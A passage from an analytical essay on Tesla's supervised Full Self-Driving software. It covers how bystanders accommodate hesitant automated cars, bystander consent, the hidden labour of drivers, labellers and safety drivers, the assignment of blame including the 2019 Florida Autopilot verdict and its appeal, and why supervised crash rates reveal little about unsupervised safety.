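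De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues (2022) counted interactions with automated shuttles at five points along a 1.2 km route in Oslo. The shuttles failed to give way at pedestrian crossings in 26% to 50% of interactions, and at one site they failed to give way to cyclists going straight on in 38%. When a vehicle does not give way, the other person usually has to. Still, few pedestrians or cyclists ignored the shuttles or behaved aggressively towards them, and this hardly changed over time. These percentages come from slow shuttles on one difficult route, so they can't be applied to FSD.

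Drivers can also object by honking. According to *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (2024), a horn can warn someone, get a stationary car moving at a green light, express anger or say hello. Sergio Passero, a doctoral student at Linköping University, studied honking at automated vehicles in *Honkable Gestalts: Why Autonomous Vehicles Get Honked At* (2024), written with Pelikan, Brown and Mathias Broth. According to his university staff profile, he works from video, and automated vehicles lack the waves, looks and occasional yells that human drivers use to coordinate with each other.

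Honking at a driverless car may achieve nothing, but in a supervised car the person supervising the software can hear the honk and act. When that happens, the person behind has noticed the software's hesitation before the supervisor did, or at least before the supervisor acted on it. Counting honks would still miss most of the times people accommodate the software, because many just wait.

In *Breaking Ground*, Mlynář, Nanchen and Ehrenzeller (2025) cite research on accommodation but study a trial from the developers' side. They rode in an automated delivery vehicle in Bern while a developer in Fribourg stayed on the phone throughout two test trips, for more than 40 minutes. On one trip he tested driving the vehicle remotely, and on the other a colleague collected data on how fast it should be going at each moment. The study has no findings about how passers-by behave around a supervised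 car. It does show the sort of data developers collect, such as a speed log, which can show that the vehicle slowed down but not that a cyclist had already slowed to let it in.

### Whether others can recognise a supervised car

These vehicles all look unusual, but a Tesla on FSD looks like any other Tesla, and other people try to negotiate with the person in the driver's seat, who may not be controlling its movements. *On the Road with an Autonomous Passenger Shuttle* describes drivers negotiating through their windscreens with gestures, nods and even lip-reading.

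In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews*, Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024) tested how much cyclists notice about who is driving. Thirty-seven people rode past a slowly approaching Toyota Yaris on a closed path at Delft University of Technology, four times without instructions and four times with them. A person drove the car throughout, but on half the passes wore a costume that looked like an empty seat. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the cyclists looked.

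After the first four rides, 11 of the 37 participants mentioned that the car sometimes had no driver. Another 19 talked about a driver without mentioning the absence, and seven did not mention a driver. For the other four rides, the researchers told them to say whether anyone was at the wheel. They answered correctly in 127 of 136 passes (93%), but they looked at the car for 44.5% of the last ten seconds, up from 27.4%, and slowed down slightly more. Checking who is driving therefore takes attention that a cyclist in real traffic may need for something else.

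The car was moving at about 10 km/h in a quiet, fenced-off area, so 93% is probably optimistic for a city street. In an earlier study that Berge and colleagues cite, only 52% of participants recognised that the car had a driver, presumably because of glare on the windscreen. A supervised car always has a driver, so a cyclist who sees one still can't tell whether the driver or the software is about to turn the wheel. Hands in the driver's lap would be a clue, if the cyclist could see that low into the car. Nobody seems to have tested whether people can tell a supervised car from one driven by hand.

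Some researchers think drivers' faces matter little, because pedestrians and cyclists decide mainly by a car's speed and distance. The Delft results partly support this view, since most of the cyclists got past the car without remarking on an empty seat. If these researchers are right, a visible driver misleads fewer people. But people would still assume a human was controlling the car, and could misread its movements.

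A visible driver also affects who gets the blame. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes comments from people who had seen driverless cars run stop signs, or signal one way and go the other. They could see that nobody was driving, so they knew to complain about the car. Someone who sees a Tesla do the same will probably blame the driver, if they complain at all.

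### Marker lights

An exterior light could show when the software is driving. Most of the Delft cyclists wanted some way to tell automated cars from others. One said it would prepare them to look inside and find people distracted. A few saw no need for it if the car was reliable, and one worried about having too much to take in. Mercedes has developed turquoise marker lights for its Level 3 system, but few makers have put such a signal on their cars. Researchers have designed plenty of prototypes, and Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, recommend that the field now consolidate its evidence and settle its disagreements instead of producing more.

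One drawback of marking a car is that people may exploit it. *How Can Autonomous Vehicles Convey Emotions to Pedestrians?* (2024) collects reports of drivers braking in front of driverless cars to force them to give way, and of pedestrians stepping out once they realised the car would stop. People in Oslo mostly did not do this, although the shuttles were obviously automated. A supervised car would also be riskier to exploit, because its driver might be holding the accelerator down.

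A light showing that Level 2 software is on raises a problem unique to that level, because the driver can override the software at any moment. Even when the light is accurate, people might take it to mean that the car will behave cautiously or that nobody inside is watching. The light could also shift the burden onto other road users, because the owner of a car that carries a warning may expect everyone else to keep clear.

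Still, a light would help the driver behind, who could leave a longer gap in case of phantom braking. It would also let witnesses report what they saw to be a software problem. For beta-stage cars, these seem better reasons for a light than communication with pedestrians, who need to know what the car will do next. The light would show them only what is controlling it.

### One needless braking

Suppose a Tesla on FSD is travelling at 30 mph beside a bicycle lane when it brakes for the shadow of a bridge. It slows at 4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds, to about 17 mph, and stays at that speed until its driver presses the accelerator two seconds later.

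The car behind is following at ten metres, which is too close but not unusual. If its driver reacts after one second and brakes as hard as the Tesla, the gap shrinks by the reaction time multiplied by the speed lost (1 s × 6 m/s), or six metres, leaving four. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds leaves one metre, and at 1.7 seconds the cars touch unless the driver brakes harder than the Tesla did.

A cyclist is riding in the bicycle lane at 18 km/h, the average top speed in the Delft experiment. The Tesla slows to 17 mph just as it draws level. The car and the bicycle are about 6.5 metres long together, so the car stays alongside for more than two and a half seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds at 30 mph. A car that slows next to a bicycle lane looks as if it is about to turn across it, so the cyclist brakes and drops back.

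Further on, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb sees the Tesla slowing, thinks it is letting them cross, and steps into the road. The driver then accelerates, and the pedestrian steps back.

| Person | Effort | Likely record |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's driver | Presses the accelerator | The Tesla's data, without the reason |
| Driver behind | Brakes hard | That car's own data, if anyone keeps it |
| Cyclist | Brakes and drops back | None |
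| Pedestrian | Steps out and back again | None |

The Tesla's outside cameras may have filmed all three of the other road users, but someone would have to save the footage and study what people did to keep clear, as Pelikan and her colleagues did with theirs. Police and insurers would have no reason to open a file, and crash rates would not include the incident, even if one of the three had prevented a crash. If the driver behind had reacted more slowly, the files would show a human driver running into the back of a Tesla.

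### Whether bystanders have to consent

Nobody asked these three people whether they wanted to share the road with unfinished software. MassRobotics' *Public-facing robots in shared spaces* classes robotaxis as machines that operate among "non-consenting members of the public". Linköping University (2024) reported that Pelikan sees a risk of conflict where people have not chosen to have robots around them. The same objection can also be made about supervised cars.

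1. Beta-stage software on public roads exposes bystanders to a risk of injury.
2. Bystanders have not agreed to this risk.
3. They have no reasonable way to avoid it.
4. It is wrong to impose a risk on people who have neither agreed to it nor can avoid it.

If all four are true, releasing the software wrongs bystanders even if it never injures them.

Bystanders almost certainly face some risk, since a car that accelerates through a red light endangers whoever is crossing. Whether the software adds to that risk is harder to say, because the same driver would also make mistakes without it. But bystanders have not agreed to the risk. Tesla's warnings went to the owners, who could decline. Nor do pedestrians agree by making room, for example by jumping back onto the kerb. Pelikan and her colleagues stress that "accommodation does not imply acceptance". In theory, people could stay away from roads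 with Teslas on them, but few could live that way. They cannot avoid only the cars whose software is on, because nothing marks those cars.

All traffic imposes risks that people have not chosen, including those from tired drivers, delivery vans and 18-year-olds with new licences, so a rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid driving altogether. A better rule is that people may impose ordinary traffic risks on each other, because nearly everyone benefits from traffic, but need a further justification for adding to those risks. Under that rule, the objection that bystanders have not consented to supervised software succeeds only if the software makes the road more dangerous for them than ordinary driving does, which is a question of fact.

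Learner drivers add to the risk, and like FSD they make mistakes while a licensed person watches and takes over. But society accepts learners because there is no other way to produce drivers. In many countries learners also display a plate, which FSD cars do not, and they have to pass an independent test before driving alone. Tesla did not have to pass a government test before releasing FSD in the United States. A fault in one software version can also turn up in a great many cars at once, whereas learners make separate mistakes. The comparison supports allowing beta-stage software on conditions like those for learners. The Dutch approval, with its official test runs and monthly reports, comes closer to those conditions than the American system does.

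Defenders of early release also say that safer cars will benefit bystanders. In *Make Room for Robots*, Moe and Andrews (2026) weigh similar benefits and harms for city robots, which may inconvenience or harm pedestrians and cyclists but could also reduce congestion and help people with disabilities. For FSD, much depends on when the benefit arrives. If a supervised car already hits fewer pedestrians than the same driver would alone, bystanders are better off today and have little reason to object. If the benefit comes only with a later version, people are being put at risk now for the safety of others, and some may be injured before that version arrives. An overall fall in crashes would not show that bystanders benefit, because occupants could become safer while cyclists faced more danger.

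The consent argument supports having somebody other than the maker and the car's owner decide on bystanders' behalf, with evidence about the risk to bystanders in particular. It does not rule out beta-stage software on public roads, because asking every pedestrian is impossible and a single refusal would close the street to everybody. Moe and Andrews report that the public wants clear rules of behaviour, consultation and the release of safety data, and argue that local officials can meet these demands with powers they already have. A local council can regulate city robots more easily than private cars, but a national authority could ask Tesla for the same data.

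## Whether supervision is hidden labour, and who answers when it fails

A pedestrian who waits for a hesitating Tesla gets nothing in return, and nobody records the wait. The owner behind the wheel also does work the software depends on, and pays Tesla for the software. *Hidden labour* is work that a system needs but that descriptions of the system leave out. *Behind the Curtain*, a Just Tech essay by a researcher who spent a year in a robotics laboratory, gives a clear example. A speaker at a technology conference asked a humanoid robot for a hug and it embraced him, while an operator hidden from the audience controlled its every movement.

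Tesla openly tells drivers using FSD to watch the road, and it has put "Supervised" in the product's name. It leaves out the driver's work mainly when it describes what the software is worth. In July 2025 its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, compared an FSD subscription to "a personal chauffeur for almost $3.33 a day", as Reuters reported in May 2026. Unlike someone who hires a chauffeur, an FSD subscriber has to watch the road and answer for the software's mistakes.

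### Heteromation

Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, who study computing and society, introduced the term *heteromation* in 2014 for an arrangement in which a machine depends on people at its margins who receive little or nothing for their work. In automation, the machine takes over a task, and in augmentation, it helps a person with one. In heteromation, the machine needs a person's help to finish its own task. For example, some websites ask visitors to click on every picture of a traffic light, which produces labels that can train image-recognition software.

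Researchers studying automated driving have since applied the term to the people who label images for cars and to the drivers who oversee them. On this view, automation moves human work elsewhere instead of removing it. The driver supplies the judgement that the software lacks, and so becomes one of its components. This position is uncomfortable because the driver, whose attention is monitored by a camera, must correct decisions whose basis nobody in the car can inspect and is then held to account for the result.

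This describes the driver's role well, but it doesn't distinguish between two possible results of an intervention. If FSD fails to slow for a pedestrian and the driver brakes, the braking keeps the trip safe. That benefits everyone involved, and the driver of an ordinary car would have had to brake too. The intervention may also give Tesla a recording it can use to improve its product, and the case for calling supervision heteromation rests mostly on that recording.

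| Contribution | Who benefits | Pay | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners supervise | The owners, and Tesla if it learns from the records | None; owners pay Tesla | Stated as a duty, often missing from claims about performance |
| Owners film and report errors | Tesla, viewers and later users | No wage; some perks and advertising income | Public, but selective |
| Safety drivers supervise test cars | Their employers | Wages | Visible on the street |
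| Labellers annotate video | The developer and its customers | Generally low wages | Almost none |
| Remote operators help driverless cars | The operating company and its passengers | Wages | Little, until something goes wrong |

Remote operators do part of the work that an FSD owner does from the driver's seat. Waymo's chief safety officer told the US Senate in 2026 that when the company's cars cannot resolve a situation alone, they rely on remote workers, including some in the Philippines. Just Tech notes that this disclosure came a few weeks after a Waymo struck a child near a school. Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas, began with safety monitors in the passenger seats and others watching remotely, whereas in Tesla's ordinary cars the customer does this work.

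### Owners who test and film

In September 2021 Galileo Russell, a YouTuber, filmed his Tesla driving under the Seattle monorail five times to test how the new version of the FSD beta handled the pillars in the road. On one run, the car swerved right across a pedestrian crossing towards several people. Russell braked, took the wheel and apologised to them. People shared the clip on Twitter as evidence that the software was dangerous, and he later deleted the video, according to Vice's *How Tesla’s ‘Self-Driving’ Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics*.

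Such owners repeated the same manoeuvres with each release and compared the results, much as a test department would. Kim Paquette, in Rhode Island, reported that the version Russell was praising failed at things her car had managed before. Another tester, Rafael Santoni, said at least 90% of his testing time never appeared in a video, because publishing it would be too much work. Tesla had these early testers sign an agreement that barred them from talking to the media and encouraged them to post "responsibly and selectively".

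Of everything owners do, testing the beta comes closest to unpaid work for Tesla, though the testers did get something in return. Most posted referral links that could earn them benefits such as free charging, some had income from their channels, and they enjoyed the testing. But several who declined to speak to Vice were less afraid of a lawsuit than of losing access to the beta. Tesla could withdraw that access at any time, which gave it some of an employer's power over people it paid no wage.

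### The people who watch the videos

Hundreds of Tesla employees in Utah review video from cars using FSD, mark examples of good and bad driving, and pass problems on to engineers. Reuters interviewed nine former labellers and a former Tesla self-driving engineer. The labellers described chronic turnover, which they blamed on monotonous work and generally low pay. Priorities kept changing, often because a news report or social media post had shown FSD making a mistake.

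A group in Palo Alto that colleagues called the "trauma team" had special permission to review footage of near-misses with pedestrians. Two of the former employees had seen clips in which FSD failed to recognise people on a crossing and the driver took over at the last second. If they remember correctly, low-paid labellers worked with footage of corrections made by unpaid drivers, and both groups were doing hidden work.

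The labellers also prepared Tesla's public demonstrations. Before the company showed its Cybercab prototypes at a film studio in October 2024, staff tested them every night for weeks, and labellers spent hundreds of hours marking kerbs and road lines on video of the route. The Utah workforce roughly doubled, to about 300, in the six months before the Austin launch. Audiences at such events saw cars driving themselves and could easily have concluded that the software needed no local preparation.

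Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not answer the agency's detailed questions. Labellers spend their days looking at selected clips, so they probably overestimate how often FSD fails. Seven of the nine said they would not trust it to drive them. Their accounts of their own pay, workload and tasks are much stronger evidence, because they experienced these directly.

### Paid safety drivers

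Companies that develop driverless cars employ safety drivers to supervise the software on test drives, roughly as Tesla's customers do on their way to work. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers in China between March and July 2022. They worked, or had worked, for eight companies and supervised cars at Levels 3 and 4. Most had previously driven for a living, and they averaged 6.8 years of professional driving, including their time as safety drivers.

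New recruits trained for a few weeks to several months, first on closed grounds and then on public roads beside a coach or a senior colleague. They took several theoretical and practical exams. One man said about half of his group had failed.

| | Safety driver in the Chinese study | FSD owner in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Experienced drivers, mostly under 40 | Anyone with a licence, a suitable car and a subscription |
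| Training | Weeks to months, partly with a coach | Tesla's instructions, other owners' advice, trial and error |
| Assessment | Several exams | None beyond the driving licence |
| Time at a stretch | Usually no more than an hour | Up to the owner |
| Duties | Safety, usable test data, sometimes fault-finding | Safety |
| Money | Receives a wage | Pays a subscription |
| After a violation | Legally responsible, and may face the employer's penalties | Legally responsible |

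The limit on driving time may matter most. Nearly all the safety drivers (24 of 26) said that supervising took much more attention than driving by hand, and few reported that their attention slipped. Chu and colleagues suggest that regular breaks and busy city streets may have kept them attentive, but add that the drivers may not have wanted to admit lapses. By contrast, *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Tesla owner who had no employer to tell him to stop after an hour and drove 7,500 miles from Connecticut to California and back, using Autopilot for 99% of the highway driving.

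Tesla's early method of selecting customers for the beta was no substitute for an exam. In 2021 it announced that it would admit owners based on their Safety Scores. According to Vice, some owners were posting within 48 hours about how to raise their scores, for instance by not braking for cyclists.

Some companies told safety drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble. Others told them to hold back so the company could collect better data, which exposed the drivers to more danger. Drivers said they ignored the instructions in an emergency and grabbed the wheel. Owners have no employer telling them when to intervene, but those making videos about how few interventions the car needs also have a reason to hold back.

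Engineers usually gave even the paid safety drivers only a rough idea of what was new in each software version, and the drivers had to find its faults in traffic. One driver had repeatedly reported an error at the same junction and felt that nobody cared. But unlike Tesla's customers, the safety drivers could ask an engineer, and several learned most of what they knew about the technology that way.

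They also carried the legal risk. If the car broke a traffic law by itself, the police penalised the person in the driver's seat. One driver said that his company compensated him for the fine but could not restore the points on his licence, which he needed to earn a living. Two-thirds thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly. One explained that if he took over just before a crash, he might be judged to have helped cause it, but if he didn't take over, he had failed to do his job.

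### Whether owners have a grievance

Tesla reports that its customers have driven 6.5 billion miles with FSD. At an average of 40 mph, which is only a guess, that took them about 160 million hours, or a year's work for about 81,000 full-time employees. No company could afford to employ that many safety drivers. But the figure overstates what customers have given Tesla, since most would have spent those hours driving anyway. Supervision adds to their burden only where it takes more effort or carries more risk than driving by hand.

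Many of the Tesla drivers interviewed in 2022 found that driving took less effort, at least with Autopilot. An owner who arrives less tired has benefited, and it would be odd to call the trip exploitation. Still, Tesla can claim to have sold that benefit only where driving is easier because the software does part of the work, not where it is easier because the driver has stopped doing some of the supervision.

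Owners also choose to use FSD and can switch it off at any time. Several of the Chinese safety drivers said they had few other ways to earn a living, so a bad arrangement would harm them more than it would harm owners. Supervising FSD could still be labour, since volunteers choose their work too, but the charge that Tesla forces supervision on its customers is mistaken.

The objection that drivers pay for software they then have to supervise is weaker than it looks, because people also pay for flat-pack furniture and then assemble it. In that case, the work is disclosed on the box and reflected in the price. Today's FSD subscribers are in much the same position, but Tesla sold early buyers the prospect of a car that would need no driver. Owners of Hardware 3 cars, which cannot drive unsupervised, have the strongest grievance. Some have supervised the software for years, and their corrections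 may have helped Tesla develop it.

Supervising one's own trip is therefore better described as self-service than as work for Tesla, and most owners have little reason to complain if they know what it involves. The claim that owners are doing work for Tesla is stronger for the records the company keeps, and for owners who deliberately test new versions. But the claim is weakened because no one outside Tesla knows how much those records contribute to each new version.

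### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when a highly automated system fails, the person nearest the controls can end up taking the blame even though they had little control over the failure. In her comparison, this person protects the technology and the company that made it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

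One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Most public accounts concentrated on the pilots, who did make serious mistakes, but the automation had limited their practice and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

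Philosophers had already worried about a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes harm and no human is properly to blame. Elish worries about almost the reverse, that people will blame somebody too easily. Some evidence supports this concern. Suryana and colleagues cite several studies in which people held the drivers of partly automated cars disproportionately responsible, even when the system's limitations left the drivers little chance to respond.

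The 2018 Uber crash shows how hard it can be to apply the crumple zone idea. A test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided against charging Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but the crumple zone idea still applies because she was the only one prosecuted.

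It is fair to blame a driver for an error to the extent that an attentive person in the same seat could have corrected it. By this test, someone who was watching a programme on a phone cannot claim to be a moral crumple zone. The Florida driver whose car waited at a red light for 45 seconds and then ran it has a better case, if his account is true. If a car moves into an oncoming lane without warning, blaming the driver may mean punishing them for slow reflexes.

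### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter standard. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had demanded that such weapons be under *meaningful human control*, and the two philosophers set out what this would require.

1. *Tracking*: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
2. *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for what it does.

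Being able to press the brake is not enough for meaningful human control. If a driver wants to obey the law and the car runs a red light, tracking has failed, even if the driver stops it halfway across. If the driver promised to be responsible without knowing that the car might do this, tracing is also in doubt.

People's reasons can also conflict. One former labeller told Reuters that cars regularly exceeded speed limits by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced its "Mad Max" mode. A car that does this tracks the wishes of a driver in a hurry but not those of a child who lives on the street. The tracking condition therefore needs a further rule for deciding whose reasons prevail.

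In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues at Delft University of Technology applied these conditions to the 2022 interviews with Tesla drivers. They searched 99 of the transcripts for passages that mentioned both a driving task and a feeling of safety or trust, then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted.

| What drivers said | The car did what they wanted | It did not |
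|---|---|---|
| They felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| They felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |

These totals combine the results for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane. Drivers never described feeling unsafe when the car behaved as they wished, but in about a quarter of the passages where it did not, they still felt safe. Some assumed that the car knew better, and others felt safe because they could step in. One kept his foot on the accelerator nearly all the time in case the car braked suddenly, and said, "That's how I feel very safe". Because he felt safe through his own readiness, his comfort is poor evidence that the software was safe.

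Suryana and colleagues examined both conditions in their 2025 study. For tracking, they looked at how drivers described four safety features. In more than 80% of mentions, lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring worked as Tesla says they do and satisfied the driver. Automatic emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. These features also work when a person is driving, so the results are little evidence of how FSD behaves at a junction.

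To judge whether responsibility could be traced to the driver, the researchers asked whether drivers stayed alert with both hands on the wheel, could correct the car, and accepted responsibility for it. Drivers followed the safety rules inconsistently, their confidence varied, and the results differed between Autopilot and the FSD beta. Responsibility was therefore harder to trace to the driver than Tesla's terms suggest.

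However, the researchers picked the driver as the responsible person because Tesla does, and they derived their criteria from Tesla's instructions. The test therefore measures how well drivers comply with Tesla's rules, but does not establish whether the driver is the right person to hold responsible. A driver might keep both hands on the wheel and accept full responsibility without knowing what last night's update will do at the next junction. The tracing condition includes understanding what the system can do, and Tesla's engineers are better placed to meet that part than any customer.

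### The duty that drivers accept

Tesla replies that drivers know their duty and accept it. Before using Autopilot, they must agree to keep their hands on the wheel and remain "in control of and responsible for" the car. The FSD beta's warning was even blunter. Reuters reports that Tesla often cites such statements when people sue it after serious crashes.

Pointing to the warning is a good reply to a driver who ignored a hazard that was plainly visible for several seconds. The instruction was clear, following it would have prevented the crash, and nobody else could have acted. If such warnings had no bearing on responsibility, no manufacturer could sell a product that needs care in use.

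The reply is weaker where a driver could not have done what the agreement demands. Nobody can promise to detect a fault before it shows, or to watch for hours without a lapse, and a company that knows this cannot solve the problem by having customers agree to do it. Tesla has also contradicted its own warnings. In November 2025 Musk told shareholders that the company was almost comfortable with letting people "text and drive", and that it would allow this within a month or two, depending on the safety statistics. Six months later it had not done so. A driver who had heard him might reasonably have thought the official rule was out of date.

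The owner's agreement with Tesla, whatever its terms, cannot settle what either of them owes to a bystander.

### The Florida verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at 62 mph and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to it. She died and he was severely injured. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, leaving 67% for McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs.

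The division of fault determined only a small part of what Tesla has to pay. Tesla's third of the compensation came to $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The other $200 million, 82% of the total, is punitive damages, which the jury imposed on Tesla alone for its own conduct.

Tesla blamed McGee entirely. He was looking for a phone, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled him about what Autopilot could do and that the system was defective. Both sides could be partly right, since a driver can be reckless partly because he trusts a system too much, and the jury evidently accepted some of each argument. McGee could have prevented the crash by leaving the phone where it was, and Tesla could have made it less likely by checking drivers' attention more strictly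 or limiting where Autopilot would run.

The verdict shows that the driver's agreement does not automatically protect the maker, and that a court can divide blame instead of assigning it all to the driver. But it came more than six years after a fatal crash. When FSD runs a red light and nobody is hurt, the driver gets the ticket and no jury considers Tesla's share of the blame. One verdict about Autopilot in 2019 is also not enough to predict how a jury would judge FSD today, which monitors the driver with a camera. Jalopnik notes that Tesla has since settled at least four other Autopilot cases, so further verdicts may be slow to come.

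The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups told the court that the award could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). A manufacturers' association objected to punishing carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The jury found that recklessness was not the only cause of the crash, so that objection is not decisive.

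The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). With Tesla's compensation at $42.6 million, that limit would reduce the total to about $170 million but leave the jury's division of fault unchanged.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Curley reported on 9 November that Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and attribute the crash to McGee's recklessness alone (2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

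## What a reliability figure measures when people correct the software

The Miami jury had to divide the blame for one crash between a driver and a carmaker. It is harder to divide the credit for avoided crashes, because the crash record doesn't show whether the software or people prevented them. If a car on FSD covers a thousand miles without a crash, the software may have driven faultlessly. Or the driver may have braked at two red lights that the software was about to run, and a cyclist may have swerved out of the way at a third.

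### Three rates

People use the word "reliability" for at least three rates. The software error rate counts the errors per mile that would lead to a crash if nobody corrected them. The supervised crash rate counts the crashes per mile while the software drives and a person supervises. The third is the crash rate the software would have alone, with no driver to correct it but with other road users still braking and swerving around it. Records from customers' cars directly show only the supervised crash rate, which a simple model connects to the other two:

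crashes per mile = *e*(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*) + *b*

Here *e* is the software error rate, *d* is the share of errors that drivers catch, *r* is the share of the remaining errors that other road users avert, and *b* is the rate of all other crashes, such as a lorry running into a Tesla at a red light. Setting *d* to zero gives the crash rate the software would have with no driver correcting it.

The table compares two invented systems. In both, other road users avert half of the errors that drivers miss, so *r* is 0.5. The comparison leaves out *b*.

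| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Software error rate | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Share of errors drivers catch | 99.9% | 90% |
| Errors drivers miss | 1 per million miles | 1 per million miles |
| Supervised crash rate | 1 per 2 million miles | 1 per 2 million miles |
| Crash rate without the driver | 1 per 2,000 miles | 1 per 200,000 miles |

Nobody could distinguish these systems by their supervised crash records. Without a driver, a car travelling 40 miles a day would crash about every 50 days with System A and about every 14 years with System B.

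Suppose the maker improves System A so that it errs a tenth as often, once every 10,000 miles, but the share of errors that drivers miss rises from 0.1% to 1%. The supervised crash rate is then 1/10,000 × 0.01 × 0.5, which is still one crash per 2 million miles.

The share of errors that drivers miss could rise because drivers pay less attention as errors become rarer, but it can also rise when drivers don't change at all. Suppose System A makes 1,000 errors in a million miles. Drivers catch 999 of them, which develop slowly, and miss one that is too sudden for anyone to catch. An update then removes 900 of the slow errors, all of which drivers were already correcting. Drivers still catch the other 99 and miss the sudden one, so the missed share rises from 0.1% to 1% even though drivers are as attentive as before.

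The model simplifies real traffic. An error that surprises the driver probably also surprises the cyclist next to the car, so other people may avert fewer of the errors that drivers miss. Supervisors also cause some crashes, for instance by braking needlessly or pressing the wrong pedal, and these belong in *b*. The value of *r* may change once the driver's seat is empty, because people may treat such a car differently.

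### From a supervised record to driving alone

A good supervised record may not be enough for a maker to conclude that its software no longer needs the driver.

1. A supervised crash rate depends on how often the software errs and on how many of its errors people correct.
2. Software with very different error rates can therefore have the same supervised crash rate.
3. When the driver leaves, nobody in the car catches the errors that the driver used to catch.
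4. Software is ready to drive alone only if its crash rate without a driver is low enough.
5. A good supervised crash rate therefore does not, by itself, show that the software is ready.

The first premise is close to a definition, and Systems A and B establish the second. People can disagree about what counts as "low enough" in the fourth, though hardly anyone would accept a crash every 2,000 miles. The third premise is the one a maker can do something about, by hiring remote staff, keeping the cars on easier streets, or programming them to stop when the software's confidence is low. But the result is a different system from the one that produced the supervised record, so it needs separate evidence.

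The supervised crash rate still gives an upper limit on the rate without a driver. If nothing else changes, that limit is the supervised rate divided by the share of software errors that drivers miss. If drivers miss at least one error in ten, removing them makes crashes at most ten times as frequent, but if they miss only one in a thousand, crashes could become a thousand times as frequent. The supervised record therefore reveals less about the software when drivers catch more of its errors. No public study seems to have measured the share of errors that drivers miss when using FSD.

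Software updates weaken the inference further. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how far one version's record can support claims about the next. In their example, an assessor who already has strong reasons to trust the design can claim with 95% confidence, after 69 million miles without a death, that the rate is at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the assessor is certain that a new version is no worse, the same claim holds for it. If the assessor is only 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own to support the same claim, and at 80% it needs about 170 million.

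Zhao and colleagues concede that this looks paradoxical. It happens because they deliberately assume the worst case that fits what the assessor knows, and a less cautious method would require fewer miles. But their general point holds under any method. An update can make the software worse even after a long run of improvements, and someone extrapolating the trend will not notice until the car fails. Tesla's 6.5 billion miles with FSD come from many versions, some older than the neural network that now drives the car.

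### What replaying interventions can show

Tesla's defenders can rightly object that many interventions are unnecessary, so anyone who counts every takeover as an averted crash will greatly overestimate the error rate. Makers can find out which interventions mattered by simulating what the car would have done without them.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, plus 65,000 with nobody at the wheel. Waymo took the car's position, speed and sensor recordings at each disengagement and let the same version of the software drive on in simulation. It then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded path. If it did, Waymo also simulated that person's reaction, because a driver normally slows down when the car ahead does.

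More than 99.9% of the disengagements led to no simulated contact. The rest led to 29 simulated contacts, in addition to 18 actual ones. The cars touched something or someone about once every 340,000 miles, and would have done so about once every 130,000 miles if the operators had not intervened. The number of contacts serious enough to set off an airbag would have risen from three to eight.

The operators also changed which kinds of crash appeared in the record. In 14 of the 18 real contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo. Of the 29 simulated contacts, two were rear-end collisions and 14 were between vehicles on crossing or turning paths. Someone who studied only the real contacts would conclude that the main danger was tailgating. Nearly all the contacts, real and simulated, involved a mistake by another road user, so the operators were often compensating for other people's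 errors, not only the software's.

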